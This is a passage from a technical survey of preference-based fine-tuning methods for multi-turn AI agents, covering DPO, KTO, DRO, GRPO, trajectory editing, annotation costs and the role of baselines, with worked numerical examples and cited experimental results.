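Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to model capacity. After DPO, the smaller model made more tool calls, 7.0 per question instead of 5.8, but chose its tools less accurately than the larger model and often ran out of room before answering. The larger model had mostly failed by stopping too early, and DPO largely fixed this. Its gain may come more from learning to finish than from learning to handle financial data better. Cao and colleagues tested only one model of each size, so other differences between the runs could also matter.

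The attempts queried a live data service. A query for a company's latest share price can return one figure to the reference model and another to the Qwen model later, so the two trajectories may not have the same starting conditions. Saving the service's responses would fix this only for queries that both models make.

### Comparing an edited trajectory with the original

One can edit the first attempt instead of collecting a second. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with 6,196 trajectories in which an agent searches the web to answer questions about images. GPT-5.4 marked which turns produced a fact that a later turn used. For a question about who founded SAGE Publishing and who set up its London office, one search returned only text the agent had already seen. No later turn used the result, so the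 mildest edit deleted that search turn. Stronger edits also merged turns that did parallel work.

The edited trajectory became the preferred one and the original became the rejected one. This needs only a pass by the annotating model, with no new attempts. Because both trajectories end in the same answer, the pair can teach the agent to work more briefly, but it contains no information about which answers are correct.

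The outcome matched this. Starting from a model fine-tuned on the original trajectories, DPO with pairs from five of the edits cut token usage from about 20,900 per question to under 5,000. Average accuracy went from 48.4% to between 46.1% and 48.9%. On MMSearch, a benchmark of search questions, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points with all five, perhaps because the agent had learned to stop searching too soon.

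A sixth set of 4,446 pairs came from a cruder edit, in which a language model marked each turn to keep or remove without first working out which turns depended on which. Although the loss included the likelihood term for the preferred trajectory, DPO on these pairs diverged, and the agent's conversations overflowed its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

When Chen and colleagues instead started with a model already fine-tuned on the crudely edited trajectories, DPO on the same pairs ran normally and raised average accuracy by 1.6 points. They conclude that the pairs had pushed the other model too far from the text it had learned to produce. Deleting part of a trajectory can leave later reasoning that refers to a result no longer in the history, so the preferred trajectory may be one that no model would generate.

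### When the source gives away the label

DPO reinforces any difference between preferred and rejected trajectories, whether or not it caused the ranking. If preferred trajectories all come from one source and rejected ones from another, the policy can reduce the loss by imitating the first source's style.

Suppose every reply in a ten-turn expert trajectory opens with a phrase typical of GPT-4, and every reply in the model's own trajectory opens with a different phrase. If training doubles the probability of the expert's phrase, the log-probability of each expert reply rises by log 2 = 0.69, and that of the whole trajectory rises by 6.9. If training also halves the probability of the model's old phrase, the log-probability of the rejected trajectory falls by 6.9. With β = 0.1, the margin is now about 1.4, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.223, and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5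 to 0.2. The agent hasn't learned any better actions, but the pair now has much less influence on the rest of its training.

Length can also reveal which trajectory is preferred, as with the long, repetitive failures that Shi and colleagues used. In the edited pairs, the preferred trajectory is always the more compact one. Some of the merged turns contain several tool calls, although the agent normally makes one call per turn when in use.

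Fine-tuning on expert trajectories first, as ETO and *FinTrace* do, should narrow the gap in style before DPO begins. ETO also lets the agent's attempt be the preferred one when it earns a higher reward, so the source doesn't always predict the label. *FinTrace* removes those pairs. Training a classifier to guess the source from the wording alone would be a simple check. If it succeeds easily, a falling DPO loss is little evidence that the agent is behaving better. Pairing successes and failures from the same model avoids most of this problem but yields fewer pairs on hard tasks.

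### What human comparisons cost

People can rank two trajectories when no automatic score exists, but they have to read both. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human comparison of two short summaries cost $0.67, based on 304 words of text and a commercial rate of $0.11 per 50 words. The same comparison by GPT-4 cost about $0.06. These are 2023 prices, and the human figure excludes the cost of training annotators.

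At the same rate per word, comparing two conversations of 1,500 words each would cost $6.60, or $66,000 for 10,000 pairs. At 240 words a minute, reading each pair would take twelve and a half minutes, before any time spent deciding. Short replies are much quicker to judge. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers paid $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single replies, or about 33 seconds per judgment if wages were the only expense.

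Even single-reply comparisons become expensive at scale. *Multilingual Large Language Models* repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that this data had more conversation turns and longer texts than existing open datasets, but the annotators still chose between two outputs rather than two finished conversations.

If a person also has to take part in both conversations, the cost rises again, and she starts the second having already seen the questions in the first. She may then offer her order number at once. Randomising which model she talks to first would balance this effect across many pairs, but wouldn't remove it from any single pair.

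Judge models are much cheaper, and in some fields they agree well with experts. In *FinTrace*, four financial specialists picked the best of three trajectories for 100 questions, and their choices closely matched a judge model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between pairs of annotators on absolute scores varied, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.979 for whether the steps followed logically but only 0.567 for the quality of the final answer, where 1 is again perfect agreement.

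### The price of branching at every turn

Comparing single turns assigns credit more precisely but requires generating many more replies. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, and at each turn the model writes two alternative replies and continues each one four times to estimate its chance of success. Each continuation runs to the end of the conversation, so it takes nine more replies from the first turn and none from the last. The ten comparisons require 380 replies in total, whereas the original conversation has ten. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of replies. Four continuations also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 25 percentage points when the success rate is 50%.

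A full tree requires the model to generate even more replies. If it writes two at every point, a ten-turn conversation has 1,024 possible endings and needs 2,046 replies.

Using only one continuation per branch takes less computation but is less reliable. When Song and colleagues tried it on WebShop, their agent scored 62.8 at best, slightly below the 63.1 from fine-tuning alone. Jiao and colleagues limited the computation by branching on only a small share of the questions and scoring the rest with their reward model. They still name computation as the main limitation, and it kept them from testing larger models and competition programming.

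### Why the pairs need replacing

According to Lambert, the two main challenges in this area are the cost of collecting preference data and the need to collect it from the model being trained. These challenges compound each other because each update to the model makes its old data less relevant.

This happens faster in conversations than in single replies. Suppose training changes the kind of reply the model gives at each turn 20% of the time. By the tenth reply, only 0.8^9, or 13%, of its conversations will have followed the old pattern throughout. The old pairs still cover late turns, but mostly after histories that the new policy rarely reaches, and they don't include the new mistakes that follow from its new replies. Improvement in the model also lowers the yield of new pairs, because a task that it used to solve half the time may now produce a failure only once in ten attempts.

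Fresh pairs help, at least for a while. Jiao and colleagues sampled new solutions from their trained model and ran a second round of training. Accuracy on LogiQA-v2 rose from 55.5% to 57.3% when they again included pairs of correct solutions, and to 56.7% when they formed pairs using only the final answers. On ReClor, another logic test, accuracy barely changed with the first method and fell slightly with the second. GRPO, starting from the same trained model, also reached 57.3% on LogiQA-v2, but it took over 40 hours on four H100 processors, while DPO took under 16. These are training times, and DPO also needs its solutions before training begins.

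ETO's gains ended sooner. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the first two rounds improved the agent, but further rounds brought no lasting improvement and performance eventually declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories. Each round's new failures replaced only the rejected trajectories in the pairs.

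M-DPO, by contrast, kept improving over three rounds in which both sides of each pair came from recent models. It also used new questions each round, so fresh successes may not fully explain the improvement. In Meta's experiments with single replies, occasional refreshes worked as well as constant ones. If the same holds for conversations, developers could collect new pairs in occasional large batches, but they would still have to generate and rank new attempts for each batch.

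## Training on trajectories that have no ranked partner

A team that can't collect ranked pairs still has the ratings and outcomes in its logs. Richemond and colleagues argue that such data is far more plentiful than comparisons, because users leave ratings while using a model, whereas companies mostly pay people to compare replies. They also expect comparisons to get harder as models improve, because judges will have to choose between two strong replies. But DPO can't train on a conversation by itself, because its loss subtracts one trajectory's implicit reward from another's.

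### Demonstrations, labels and scores

The simplest unranked data is a demonstration, an unlabeled conversation that someone considers worth imitating, such as a transcript from the shop's best human agent. It can teach the model the task's format and what competent replies look like, but it contains no examples to avoid.

Other conversations have a label that marks them as good or bad, such as a thumbs-up or a record of whether the customer got a refund. These can also teach the model what to avoid. Unlike such labels, a ranked pair doesn't show whether the preferred reply was any good, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Suppose the preferred replies in a dataset deserve about 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, while the model already writes replies worth 9. Making the preferred replies more likely could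 then make the model worse. In UltraFeedback, about 80% of the preferred replies came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which people have often trained on that dataset.

A score, such as one to five stars, also distinguishes a barely acceptable conversation from an excellent one, a difference that DPO's labels don't record. But scores are useful only if raters use the scale in a similar way.

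### The missing baseline

When two replies answer the same prompt, log Z(x) cancels. With only one reply it stays in the formula:

β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

Whether a reply should become more or less likely therefore depends on how its reward compares with a baseline for the prompt. For a conversation, the baseline is V(s_1), the value of the opening message.

Suppose half of the shop's complaints are easy and end well 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and end well 10% of the time. If we use the overall success rate of 50% as the baseline for both, each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. Replies to easy complaints then average +0.4 and replies to hard ones average −0.4, whatever the model wrote.

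This can reverse what the model learns. Suppose that asking for a photo of the damage raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on both kinds of complaint, but that the shop's current model asks mostly in hard cases:

| Complaints | Asked for a photo | Didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 conversations, 94% succeed | 80 conversations, 89% succeed |
| Hard | 80 conversations, 11% succeed | 20 conversations, 6% succeed |
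| All | 100 conversations, 27.6% succeed | 100 conversations, 72.4% succeed |

With the common baseline, asking for a photo averages −0.224 and not asking averages +0.224. With separate baselines of 0.9 for easy complaints and 0.1 for hard ones, asking averages +0.04 on easy complaints and +0.01 on hard ones, while not asking averages −0.01 on easy and −0.04 on hard.

A large network reads the complaint, so it could in principle learn to treat easy and hard complaints separately. But its replies to all complaints depend on the same weights, so making photo requests less likely in hard cases can make them rarer in easy cases too. Even if the network separated the two kinds perfectly, training would lower the probability of every logged reply to a hard complaint, and the lost probability could go to replies that nobody has tried.

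A pair avoids the problem because both attempts deal with the same complaint.

### KTO: good and bad labels with a shared reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss for single replies labelled good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. In the 1992 version of the theory, a typical person values a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and a loss of z dollars at −2.25 × z^0.88. By this formula, losing $100 feels about as bad as winning $250 feels good.

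KTO applies the same idea to a reply's log-ratio, written ℓ. The exponent 0.88 made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function σ, which also flattens out for large gains and losses. The loss for one reply is

good reply: λ_D × σ(β(z_0 − ℓ))

bad reply: λ_U × σ(β(ℓ − z_0))

Here z_0 is the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable replies. Training always raises the log-ratio of a good reply and lowers that of a bad one. The reference point affects only the size of the gradient.

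With β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the push is strongest at ℓ = z_0, where it is 0.025. When ℓ is 30 above or below z_0, it falls to 0.0045. DPO's push on a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of 3 is 0.095, close to its maximum. KTO, by contrast, barely trains on a reply labelled good if the policy has already made it very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels. They acknowledge that it can also make the model ignore difficult examples with correct labels, and they suggest countering this with a lower β and more passes through the data.

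In theory, z_0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Estimating it properly would require sampling new replies during training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of prompts and replies, matches each prompt with the next prompt's reply, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. It sets z_0 to zero if the average is negative and doesn't differentiate through z_0.

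Suppose training has made polite openings more likely after every prompt. The mismatched replies become more likely too, so z_0 rises. If a good reply has become more likely only because of its polite opening, its gain is still close to z_0, so training keeps pushing its probability up strongly until it gains more than replies in general.

But z_0 is the same for the whole batch, so it can't correct for the difficulty of a prompt. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for assuming that every prompt in a batch has the same partition function. The consequence shows up if we work out the average loss for a reply that succeeds with probability p. With equal weights and s = σ(β(ℓ − z_0)), it is

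p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p + (1 − 2p)s

If p is above one half, the loss falls as s rises, so training raises the reply's probability, and if p is below one half, training lowers it. In the shop's logs, KTO would therefore lower the probability of both kinds of reply to hard complaints, including the photo requests that work better.

The weights λ_D and λ_U move this cutoff, which is λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of good replies is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. With one good reply for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, this gives a λ_D between 10 and 15. When λ_D = 10, the cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%, which is also the share of good replies in the log. Exactly balanced weights therefore make the log's overall success rate a common baseline, with the same confusion between easy and hard tasks.

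KTO also handles disagreement among judges differently from DPO. If 60% of judges prefer reply A and 40% prefer B, DPO's ideal policy with β = 0.1 multiplies the reference model's ratio of A to B by about 58. B can still be more likely than A if the reference model favoured B by more than that factor. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's ideal policy always produces A when the weights are equal, and they count this as an advantage. This result also means the reference model doesn't limit how far KTO's ideal policy moves away from it.

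### DRO: scores with a learned baseline

The method of Richemond and colleagues, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), estimates the missing baseline directly. A second network learns a value V(x) for each prompt, and both networks minimise

L = ½ × (r(x, y) − V(x) − βℓ)²

In the earlier example with three replies and β = 1, the rewards were 1, 0 and 0, and log Z(x) was 0.620. If V(x) = 0.620 and the log-ratios are 0.380, −0.620 and −0.620, the loss is zero for all three replies. Richemond and colleagues prove that the best policy together with V(x) = β log Z(x) is the only solution if the data covers every reply the reference model can write.

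At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so V(x) moves towards the average score for similar prompts, which in the shop's case is 0.9 for easy complaints and 0.1 for hard ones. A success on an easy complaint then pushes the reply up by 0.1, and a failure pushes it down by 0.9. On hard complaints, the push is 0.9 up for a success and 0.1 down for a failure. As the log-ratio grows, the term βℓ counteracts the push, which keeps the policy close to the reference model.

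An accurate V(x) matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning. When the policy samples its own replies, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because

Σ_y π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Logged replies come from a different distribution than the policy's, so the sum usually isn't zero and a wrong baseline pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in the policy's log-probabilities. The bound grows with the error in V(x), is larger for small β, and is zero if the policy matches the distribution that produced the data.

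If each prompt appears only once, V(x) can't average several replies to it. The network has to estimate from the prompt's wording how such complaints usually turn out, so its estimate won't account for facts that aren't in the text, such as a delivery date outside the refund period.

If each prompt had two replies, we could drop V(x) and estimate the baseline by averaging over the two. Richemond and colleagues show that the loss then depends only on the difference between the replies, and that it becomes the IPO loss if we replace the difference in reward with a preference label.

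The researchers tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two T5 language models, which have 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Google's PaLM 2 judged DRO's replies better than KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. The researchers tried three values of KTO's β and kept the best, but used a default for DRO. However, KTO had less information to learn from. It needs good or bad labels, so they labelled a reply good if its score was above the batch average, which discards how far the score was from that average.

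Another experiment tests the baseline more directly. After a shorter training run, DRO with a separate value for each prompt beat the fine-tuned starting model in 76.6% of comparisons, while DRO with a single value for the whole batch beat it in 72.1%. When PaLM 2 compared the two versions directly, it preferred the one with separate values 54.9% of the time. Knowing which prompts tend to get high scores therefore seems to help modestly, at least with small models. But several examples could share a prompt, so V(x) may have been easier to learn than it would be from real logs.

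To apply DRO to a conversation, one could replace ℓ with the sum of the log-ratios over turns and V(x) with V(s_1). The resulting loss would have a baseline for the opening message but, like M-DPO, no correction for lucky and unlucky answers.

### M-KTO on the same tasks as M-DPO

Xiong and colleagues derived M-KTO, a multi-turn version of KTO, alongside M-DPO. M-KTO sums the log-ratios of the model's replies and leaves the tool's output out of the loss. Its reference point is the KL divergence summed over turns. Like M-DPO, it assumes that the history determines each answer.

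The table compares single-turn and multi-turn KTO on maths problems that the model solves with a Python interpreter. It gives the percentage solved, first on GSM8K and then on MATH. Single-turn KTO treats the interpreter's output as text the model wrote.

| Base model | M-DPO | M-KTO | Single-turn KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 83.9 / 51.2 | 82.1 / 49.5 | 80.6 / 49.0 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 81.5 / 50.1 | 81.6 / 49.6 | 80.2 / 48.6 |
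| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.7 / 46.7 | 81.3 / 46.3 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 86.3 / 54.5 | 86.1 / 54.5 | 85.4 / 52.9 |

M-DPO scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, and its average lead was 0.7 points. Most of that lead comes from one model, Gemma-1.1-it-7B. M-KTO beat single-turn KTO every time, so the mask helps here too.

M-KTO may have done slightly worse than it could have because Xiong and colleagues mostly reused M-DPO's settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's.

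The experiment compares two losses but doesn't test unpaired data. For each question, the team added one correct and one incorrect attempt to M-KTO's training set, as they did to form a pair for M-DPO. They therefore still had to sample attempts at each question until they had one of each.

### Imitating successes

Supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories needs neither failures nor a baseline. The loss trains the policy to match the mix of replies among the successes for each kind of prompt. In the shop's logs, photo requests appear in 80% of all conversations about hard complaints and 88% of the successful ones. For easy complaints, the figures are 20% and 21%. If the model distinguishes the two kinds of complaint, training shifts its replies in the right direction for both.

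The shifts are small, though, because the method leaves out the failures and trains mostly on what the model already does well. Nine out of ten successes in these logs come from easy complaints.

In Xiong and colleagues' maths experiments, M-KTO beat fine-tuning on correct attempts by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Fine-tuning on successes can work better when the model is still bad at the task. In Song and colleagues' WebShop test without expert data, it improved the model, while training on ranked pairs made it worse.

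### Policy gradients on fresh attempts

Reinforcement learning can use trajectory scores without any ranking. The basic policy gradient method lets the current policy complete a task, then changes the weights in the direction

(u(τ) − b) × Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where u(τ) is the score and b is a baseline. Every reply in the trajectory gets the same weight, positive or negative.

Because the policy generated these replies itself, a wrong baseline adds noise to the updates but doesn't bias their average. With a common baseline of 0.5, every conversation about an easy complaint pushes the policy by 0.5 in one direction or the other, so the average squared push is 0.25. A baseline of 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, so it needs only one attempt per task.

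GRPO's baseline is the average score of its group of attempts. If two out of eight succeed, the baseline is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight have the same result, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Like training on pairs of the model's own attempts, GRPO is therefore of little use on very easy and very hard tasks, and it needs an environment that can restart.

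All these methods need fresh attempts throughout training. A run with 1,000 updates and 64 conversations per update would use 64,000 conversations. Old logs can't replace them without a correction for the difference between the old and new policies. Such corrections reweight each old reply by how likely it is under the new policy, and Richemond and colleagues warn that these weights can vary wildly from one reply to the next.

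It is hard to tell whether fresh attempts help enough in conversations to justify generating them. Meta's 2025 comparison, in which online DPO and GRPO nearly tied, used single replies. Song and colleagues' failed PPO run may not be typical, and the 2026 study of GOPO didn't include DPO.

### Splitting pairs into single items

Most evidence about the value of pairing comes from single replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO trained on n preference pairs with KTO trained on the same data split into 2n separate replies. For KTO, they labelled every preferred reply good and every rejected one bad, which they call a naive assumption. They trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public datasets, and had GPT-4 compare the models' replies with those in the fine-tuning data.

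After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning first, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant for those with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. The results for small models are weak evidence, because in an earlier test on the same models, DPO and other preference methods brought almost no gain over fine-tuning alone up to 7 billion parameters.

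The team also tested an even cruder method, a version of PPO run on the fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for each preferred reply and −1 for each rejected one. It matched DPO on every model except the largest.

KTO outperformed DPO most clearly when used to train a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. The model solved 39.0% of GSM8K problems before preference training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. Removing the reference point z_0 lowered KTO's score by 4 points, so even a shared reference point helped.

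*As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later comparison, is much less favourable to KTO. It evaluated versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that another team had trained with different losses. For each prompt, that team had sampled five replies from the model, and a reward model had picked the best and the worst. The DPO version won 62.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the KTO version won 45.8%. On GSM8K, KTO did better, scoring 78.8% to DPO's 70.5%. The original model scored 36.1% on Arena-Hard and 78.5% on GSM8K, so KTO may simply have changed it less. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two methods were close.

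The two sets of results may be compatible. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO when preferences contain little noise or contradiction, and KTO otherwise. Their datasets combined the judgments of many people, while choosing the best and worst of five replies with a single reward model gives larger and more consistent differences between the paired replies.

### Taking the partner away

Splitting pairs leaves both replies to each prompt in the data, so it doesn't test what happens when the partner is missing. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding up to 90% of the good replies before training Llama-7B, which left most of the bad replies without a partner. To compensate, they raised λ_D, the weight on good replies, to 13.33. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full dataset, but Llama-7B was one of the models that had gained little from preference training.

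In another test, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. For one version of KTO, they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred that version's replies to the ones in the fine-tuning data 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the replies and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure had a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so KTO with one reply per prompt did about as well as DPO with pairs, but the difference was too small to show that it did better.

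Mao and colleagues varied the share of pairs step by step, using a loss of their own that treats every reply separately. It limits the push on each token. In a rejected reply, the push weakens as the token's probability falls below the reference model's, so the loss needs no partner to stop that probability from collapsing. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and randomly removed one reply from some of the pairs:

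| Prompts that kept both replies | Wild-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.2 | 36.1 | 78.5 | 6.8 |
| 0% | 36.0 | 48.4 | 80.1 | 9.4 |
| 25% | 36.2 | 49.7 | 77.9 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 51.4 | 76.4 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 37.5 | 52.1 | 77.0 | 9.3 |

Without any pairs, the model still made 82% of the full gain on Wild-Bench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and 77% of the gain on Arena-Hard. Its maths scores were slightly better than with all the pairs. Removing one reply from every pair also halves the data, so the missing partner may explain only part of the shortfall on the two benchmarks.

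However, none of these experiments reproduces the main difficulty of real logs, which is that easy tasks get good labels more often than hard ones. In the shop's logs, easy complaints get them nine times as often. In the experiments, each prompt started with at least one better and one worse reply, and the researchers chose at random which to remove. Every prompt was therefore about equally likely to keep a good reply, so the experiments don't test how well a common baseline works when some tasks are easier than others. Mao and colleagues describe their own test as "merely a simulation" that may not reflect real applications.

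Real ratings also come only from users who choose to leave them. If angry customers rate more often than satisfied ones, the success rate in the labelled data will be lower than the true rate, and the gap may be larger for some kinds of complaint than for others.

Anchored preference optimisation (APO), the method that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose, shows how little separates some paired losses from unpaired ones. For a pair, one version of its loss is

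L = −σ(βℓ_w) + σ(βℓ_l)

where ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected replies. Each term contains only one reply, so we can use either term without the other. Apart from a constant, this is KTO's loss with equal weights and z_0 = 0. A second version, for models that are already better than the preferred replies, lowers the probability of both replies while widening the gap between them. That version does need the pair.

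### Combining a few pairs with many single replies

A small number of comparisons can help label a larger set of single replies. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) do this in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* with unlabelled replies written for supervised fine-tuning. They score each reply by its average log-probability per token under the model, as SimPO does. They use the compared pairs to estimate the score distributions of preferred and rejected replies, then choose the threshold that would misclassify the fewest replies. They treat unlabelled replies that score above the threshold as good and those below it as bad. Training begins with only the pairs and gradually gives more weight to the unlabelled replies.

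Lee and colleagues report that Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained this way with 1% of UltraFeedback, consistently beat strong baselines trained on 10% of it. That would greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. But methods such as DPO can't use the extra fine-tuning replies, so some of the gain may come from training on more good text.

Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separating all preferred replies from all rejected ones exists with high probability if the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, but their condition is demanding. For 1,000 pairs and a probability of 95%, it requires a gap of about nine standard deviations. In practice, they accept some errors. A single threshold also reintroduces a common baseline for all prompts, even though some questions have much more predictable answers than others. An expert's correct but unusually worded answer could therefore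 be labeled bad.

A developer whose logs include user reactions can also train a reward model to predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up, sample two new replies to the same prompt, and rank them with the model. The prompt's difficulty affects both predictions equally, so it has little effect on the ranking. The pairs are only as good as the reward model. For whole conversations, the developer still needs a simulator to produce the second attempt.

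| Data | What to collect | What the loss has to estimate | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Trajectories worth imitating | Nothing | Mistakes to avoid, and differences in quality |
| Single trajectories marked good or bad, as in M-KTO | One labelled trajectory per starting point, including failures | A reference point shared by the batch | Degrees of success, and the difference between easy and hard tasks |
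| Single trajectories with scores, as in a multi-turn DRO | One trajectory per starting point, scored on a consistent scale | The value of each starting point | Accuracy wherever that value is wrong |
| A few pairs and many unlabelled replies | A small set of comparisons and existing fine-tuning data | A threshold between good and bad | Certainty about most of the labels |
| Fresh attempts with scores, as in PPO | New trajectories from the current policy throughout training | A value for each state, mainly to reduce noise | The use of old logs |
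| Fresh groups of attempts, as in GRPO | Several new trajectories from each starting point throughout training | Nothing beyond the group's average | Groups with identical results, and the use of old logs |
| Ranked pairs, as in M-DPO | Two trajectories from the same starting point, one better than the other | Nothing, because V(s_1) cancels | Ties, the size of the difference, and whether either trajectory was good |
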